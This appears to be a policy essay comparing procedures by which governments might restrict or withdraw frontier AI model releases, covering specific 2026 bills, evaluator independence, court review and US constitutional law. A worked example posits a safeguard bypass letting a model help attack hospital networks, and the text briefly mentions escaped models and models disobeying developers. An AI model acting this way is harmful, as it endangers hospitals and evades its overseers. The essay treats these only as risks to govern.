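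The favouritism in the election example could also happen under private control. A chief executive who supported one candidate could give that campaign the newest model and withhold it from the other. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing a particular party early access. There is a 49% chance that at least one refuses, but only a 0.8% chance that all three do. A single gatekeeper with the same 20% chance of refusing would shut the party out 20% of the time. Favouritism would therefore be more common under private control, but the party could usually get an equally good model from another company.

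This protection depends on the companies being independent and having models of similar quality. If one model is far better than the others, its owner can effectively decide which applications are released. Voters can remove a government but have no say over a chief executive. However, a government can combine control over releases with criminal penalties, taxes and investigations, powers that no AI company has.

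Competition may not last, either, because a company that used its best AI to build better AI could pull so far ahead that its rivals never caught up. Forethought thinks governments could reduce this risk by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Both remedies would work only if the state were strong enough to enforce them against the most powerful company in the country.

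A weak state might wait too long to restrain an AI company. Forethought's 2026 note argues that a private company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the company's government starts with far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. This assumes that officials notice the danger in time, which is harder if they never see a model before its release. The American government showed in June that it could take a model off the market within hours. Most other countries can only block an American company's products within their own borders.

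Spreading power among many organisations doesn't guarantee accountability. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used by states, including licence-plate cameras in the United States and a surveillance platform in China. Centralised systems under security or military institutions often escaped formal oversight. In fragmented systems, responsibility was spread over so many parties that it was hard to hold any of them to account. These systems are used for surveillance and policing, so they offer only indirect evidence about releases. But something similar could happen with a release if a developer, a cloud provider and a government agency each assumed another had checked the model.

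Whether public control over releases concentrates power depends on what it replaces. If one company were far ahead of the rest, even a flawed public authority could be an improvement, because someone outside the company could refuse a release. But the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a customer turned away by one can often go to another. Under those conditions, a secretive authority with wide discretion probably concentrates power more than it restrains it.

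## Ways to limit the authority's power

Most rules that limit the authority's discretion also reduce its control over timing. For example, requiring a judge's permission to withdraw a model makes it harder for an official to use a withdrawal to punish a critic, but it also prevents the official from stopping a dangerous model as soon as someone discovers the danger.

Three American proposals from 2026 differ on whether officials must go to court before they act. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would let officials act first and answer to a court later. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representative Ted Lieu from the same month, would do the same. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make officials ask a court first. *Anthropic's weak AI bill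 undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describe the draft's main terms.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
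| What has to be true | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Much the same | A serious incident has already happened |
| When a court gets involved | Before the order | After a final order | After any order |
| Outside evaluators | Register, but need no licence | Need a licence | None |

Congress may pass something else. Semafor reported in September that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing, and its text wasn't public.

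### Criteria and proof

If the authority publishes its approval criteria, developers know what they have to do, and an official can't invent a new condition to extract a favour. *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, complained that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew the requirements for releasing a model. If so, publication alone wouldn't have helped, because officials had no criteria to publish.

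Requiring officials to follow written criteria takes away little of their control over timing. They lose only the ability to act on a danger that the criteria leave out, until they revise them. But officials can evade the requirement by writing vague criteria. Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test on which two honest people can disagree. The Secretary must also apply the department's published methods before finding an imminent risk, but only if the department has published any, so the Secretary has more freedom if it publishes none.

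The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests show that 60 of 100 models are safe and five are dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other 35. The state holds back 40 models if developers have to prove safety, but only five if it has to prove danger.

Putting the burden of proof on the state prevents officials from delaying a model just by saying they are unconvinced. It also gives up control over all 35 doubtful models, and it rewards developers for not testing, because the state can't prove what nobody has measured. A reasonable compromise would require the developer to run certain tests and hand over the results, then require the state to justify a refusal. Officials could still weaken the rule by judging their own evidence. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for an order but can also choose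 the hearing officer.

### Deadlines and expiry dates

If a developer may release its model once a deadline passes, officials can't block the model by doing nothing. But they also lose control over any model they haven't finished reviewing. Suppose the deadline is one month and the staff can review two models in that time. If five developers each submit a model on the same day, three models can be released unreviewed. Reviewers may also rush, as the FDA's seem to have done just before their deadlines. Officials can evade the deadline by refusing approval on the last day, or by asking for more documents and restarting the review period.

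Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the request is automatically denied if no answer comes within five days. The developer can still go to court, but officials don't have to explain why they rejected the request.

Expiry dates stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through neglect. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act have no expiry date. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final order at most 90. Officials keep most of their control, because they can renew a final order if they make a new finding based on current facts. But the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, and with just one, the restriction could last up to 225 days, long enough for many models to become obsolete.

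Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of licensing for AI models, point out that licences which lapse unless renewed would spare the government an indefinite obligation to developers. But every renewal gives an official a new chance to ask the developer for a favour. To limit abuse, restrictions should expire much sooner than permissions.

### Who assesses and who decides

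An official who both tests a model and decides what happens to it can shape the evidence to suit the decision. The FRONTIER Act therefore requires the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators to carry out regular assessments. Evaluators send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so neither can see it first and press for changes. Evaluators who see an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

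This separation may cause a few days' delay, but the Secretary still controls the timing and can reject the experts' advice. Officials can also get around it by choosing friendly experts or by silencing others, as they reportedly did when they had CAISI pause its public reports.

Using several evaluators protects against one evaluator's mistake or bias, provided the developer can't pick the most lenient. Hashim cites Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects auditors under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Bot Mutiny reports that AI companies could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on results. Evaluators would still have a reason to be lenient, because a strict one can lose next year's contract.

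Developers also choose their evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, but Commerce must revoke an evaluator's licence if it approves inadequate precautions. The threat of losing the licence matters a great deal because the bill protects evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Assigning evaluators at random would be a simple improvement. Requiring several evaluators to agree would reduce control over timing more, because the decision would have to wait for the slowest one.

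### Courts and Congress

Courts can stop officials from restricting a model without a legal reason, if they hear the case in time. A court that reviews an order only after it takes effect does little to limit the authority's control, because the model can stay offline until the court rules. Officials can also avoid a ruling by withdrawing the order first. Commerce lifted the June controls on Anthropic's models a week after Legion Legaltech sued, though the lawsuit may not have been the reason.

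Under the FRONTIER Act, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A Secretary who lets the provisional order lapse may never have to defend it before a judge. The 18-day restriction on Fable would have fit within the 45 days allowed for a provisional order. The developer could still demand a hearing inside the department, and Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

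Anthropic's draft closes this gap but gives up far more control. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Judges would hear about that harm anyway, because Commerce has to prove the danger, but the wording favours the developer in a close case.

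The draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) had wanted any federal override of state law to be narrow, with doubtful cases decided in the states' favour.

After criticism of its draft bill, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino adds that the draft leaves out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz grants that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but takes this one as a sign of how weak a compromise Anthropic would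 accept.

Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security and escaped models, but sees the draft as a whole as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. Anthropic has good reason to want that protection. The draft would make a repeat of the June directive much harder, but it would slow the response to a real emergency.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. An override would let Congress lift a restriction that is legal but most members consider wrong. It would not reduce officials' control over timing unless Congress used it, and officials could evade it by keeping a restriction secret.

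In practice, Congress would rarely be able to overrule a determined president. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, it can cancel an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. A stronger rule would end every restriction after 90 days unless Congress passed an extension, but then a dangerous model could return to the market because a divided Congress failed to act.

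### What American law may already require

Some of these safeguards may be legally required in the United States. That depends largely on whether courts treat AI models as speech, which the Supreme Court has never decided. Mark and Scher, who support licensing, think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms used in training, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. They think it probably also protects what people write with a model's help, but not the model's weights, which are instructions to a machine.

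If releasing a model is speech, blocking the release in advance is a prior restraint, which courts almost never allow. The government has to show that publishing would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so a court order can also fail when a substitute is available.

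A ban on publishing AI research would face this strict test, but a licensing system for releases would probably face an easier one. The licensing system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify each refusal. These conditions might not apply if a court found that the system was neutral about the content of models' output. The secret American framework would probably fail the requirement for clear standards if a court treated it as a licence.

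Officials also need a law that gives them the power to license. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has a general power to restrict AI releases. Nine months after they wrote, the Commerce Department issued a directive against Anthropic using export controls. Their argument makes the legal basis for that directive look weaker.

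Even with a new law, writing the rules could take most of a year. The White House budget office can spend 90 days reviewing a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the drafting, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main rules. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive several of these steps. But public comment is a safeguard because it lets outsiders see the criteria before they take effect. Congress could keep the comment requirement for general criteria and waive it for urgent technical updates.

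Developers also have a right to fair treatment, so the government normally has to offer a hearing before it takes away a licence. Courts have let officials seize spoiled food before holding a hearing, and they would probably allow the same for a model that posed an imminent danger.

A developer could also sue if officials singled it out. In 2000 the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue her village for demanding a 33-foot strip of land in return for a water connection when it required only 15 feet from her neighbours. But she had to argue that the difference had no rational basis, and an official who restricts an AI model can nearly always offer a safety reason.

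### One report, four procedures

Suppose a respected university laboratory reports that, with the right wording, anyone can get past the safeguards of a widely used hosted model and have it help attack hospital networks. The flaw might be serious, or the model might only be repeating what other models already tell people. Experts need eight days to find out. The developer thinks the report is wrong and refuses to change anything in the meantime.

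Under executive discretion, an official can order a model offline the same evening a report arrives, before anyone has checked it. The developer can protest, negotiate or sue, and its customers can try to sue too. The model stays offline until officials decide to let it return, which took 18 days for Fable.

If officials need a court order before they can restrict a model, as in Anthropic's draft, the model stays available while an evaluator tests it. If the testing takes eight days, the evaluator uses the full 72 hours the draft allows to notify Commerce, Commerce needs four days to write its petition, and the judge needs ten to rule, the order comes on day 25. The developer can contest every claim before it loses anything, and the judge has to consider losses to the developer's users, but a hospital that could be attacked in the meantime may have no part in the case.

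A fixed deadline ends a suspension after a set time, such as 14 days, unless officials have shown in writing that the danger is real. The developer can object but doesn't need to, because the suspension ends if officials do nothing. Nobody else can stop the model from returning. If the experts are too busy to meet the deadline, a dangerous model comes back.

Under a majority panel, five experts from different organisations decide whether to suspend a model, which stays available until three of them vote to suspend it. They test the model for eight days and vote on the ninth. The developer can present its own evidence, and members who lose the vote can publish their reasons. An official who wanted the model removed for political reasons would have to persuade three members.

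| Procedure | Days a seriously flawed model stays in use | Days users lose if the flaw is trivial |
|---|---|---|
| Executive discretion | 0 | 18 |
| Court order | 25 | 0 |
| Deadline with default release | 0, if the experts finish in time | Up to 14 |
| Majority panel | 9 | 0 |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw is serious. Leaving a seriously flawed model in use does a net harm of 10 units a day, and withdrawing a sound one does its users 1 unit of harm a day. If the experts finish on time and judge correctly, the expected harm is 16.2 units under executive discretion, 25 under a court order, up to 12.6 under the deadline and 9 under the panel. If a serious flaw does 100 units of harm a day instead, the expected harm rises to 250 under the court order and 90 under the panel but stays the same under the other two. Waiting for a careful decision therefore makes sense when the potential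 harm is moderate, but immediate suspension is better when it is catastrophic.

A combination does better than any of the four options alone. If an official could suspend the model immediately but only the panel could extend the suspension on day 9, the expected loss would be 8.1 at either level of harm. The FRONTIER Act works similarly, except that the Secretary makes both decisions. It also allows an order to cover only certain users or uses. Officials could then switch off the model's help with hacking while schools kept using the rest, so a mistaken suspension would do much less damage.

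The AI Kill Switch Act might not yet give officials power over this model, because it requires an incident outside structured testing. But it defines lost control to include a model disobeying its developer in any "high-stakes context", and an official who wanted to act could argue that helping to attack a hospital qualifies.

### What no procedure fixes

These safeguards work only if officials obey the law or can be made to. The FRONTIER Act would be the only legal basis for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and any other order on that ground would be unenforceable. But an official could get around this limit by citing a different ground, such as trade policy or foreign military use. The Center for American Progress wants to require disclosure and court review whatever legal power officials use, which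 would make this harder.

Neither approach does much to limit informal pressure. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, so there was no order for a court to cancel. A government that buys a company's products and can investigate its executives can pressure it without a written threat. Congress could require developers to publish such requests, but a company that got something in return for agreeing would have little reason to disclose them.

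The other problem is that some developers are outside the authority's reach. An order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them break it. The AI Kill Switch Act initially covers only companies that offer access to a large model through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. If the model in the hospital example came from a foreign laboratory that had published its weights, the four procedures could at most stop American companies from hosting it. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could still use it to attack hospitals.
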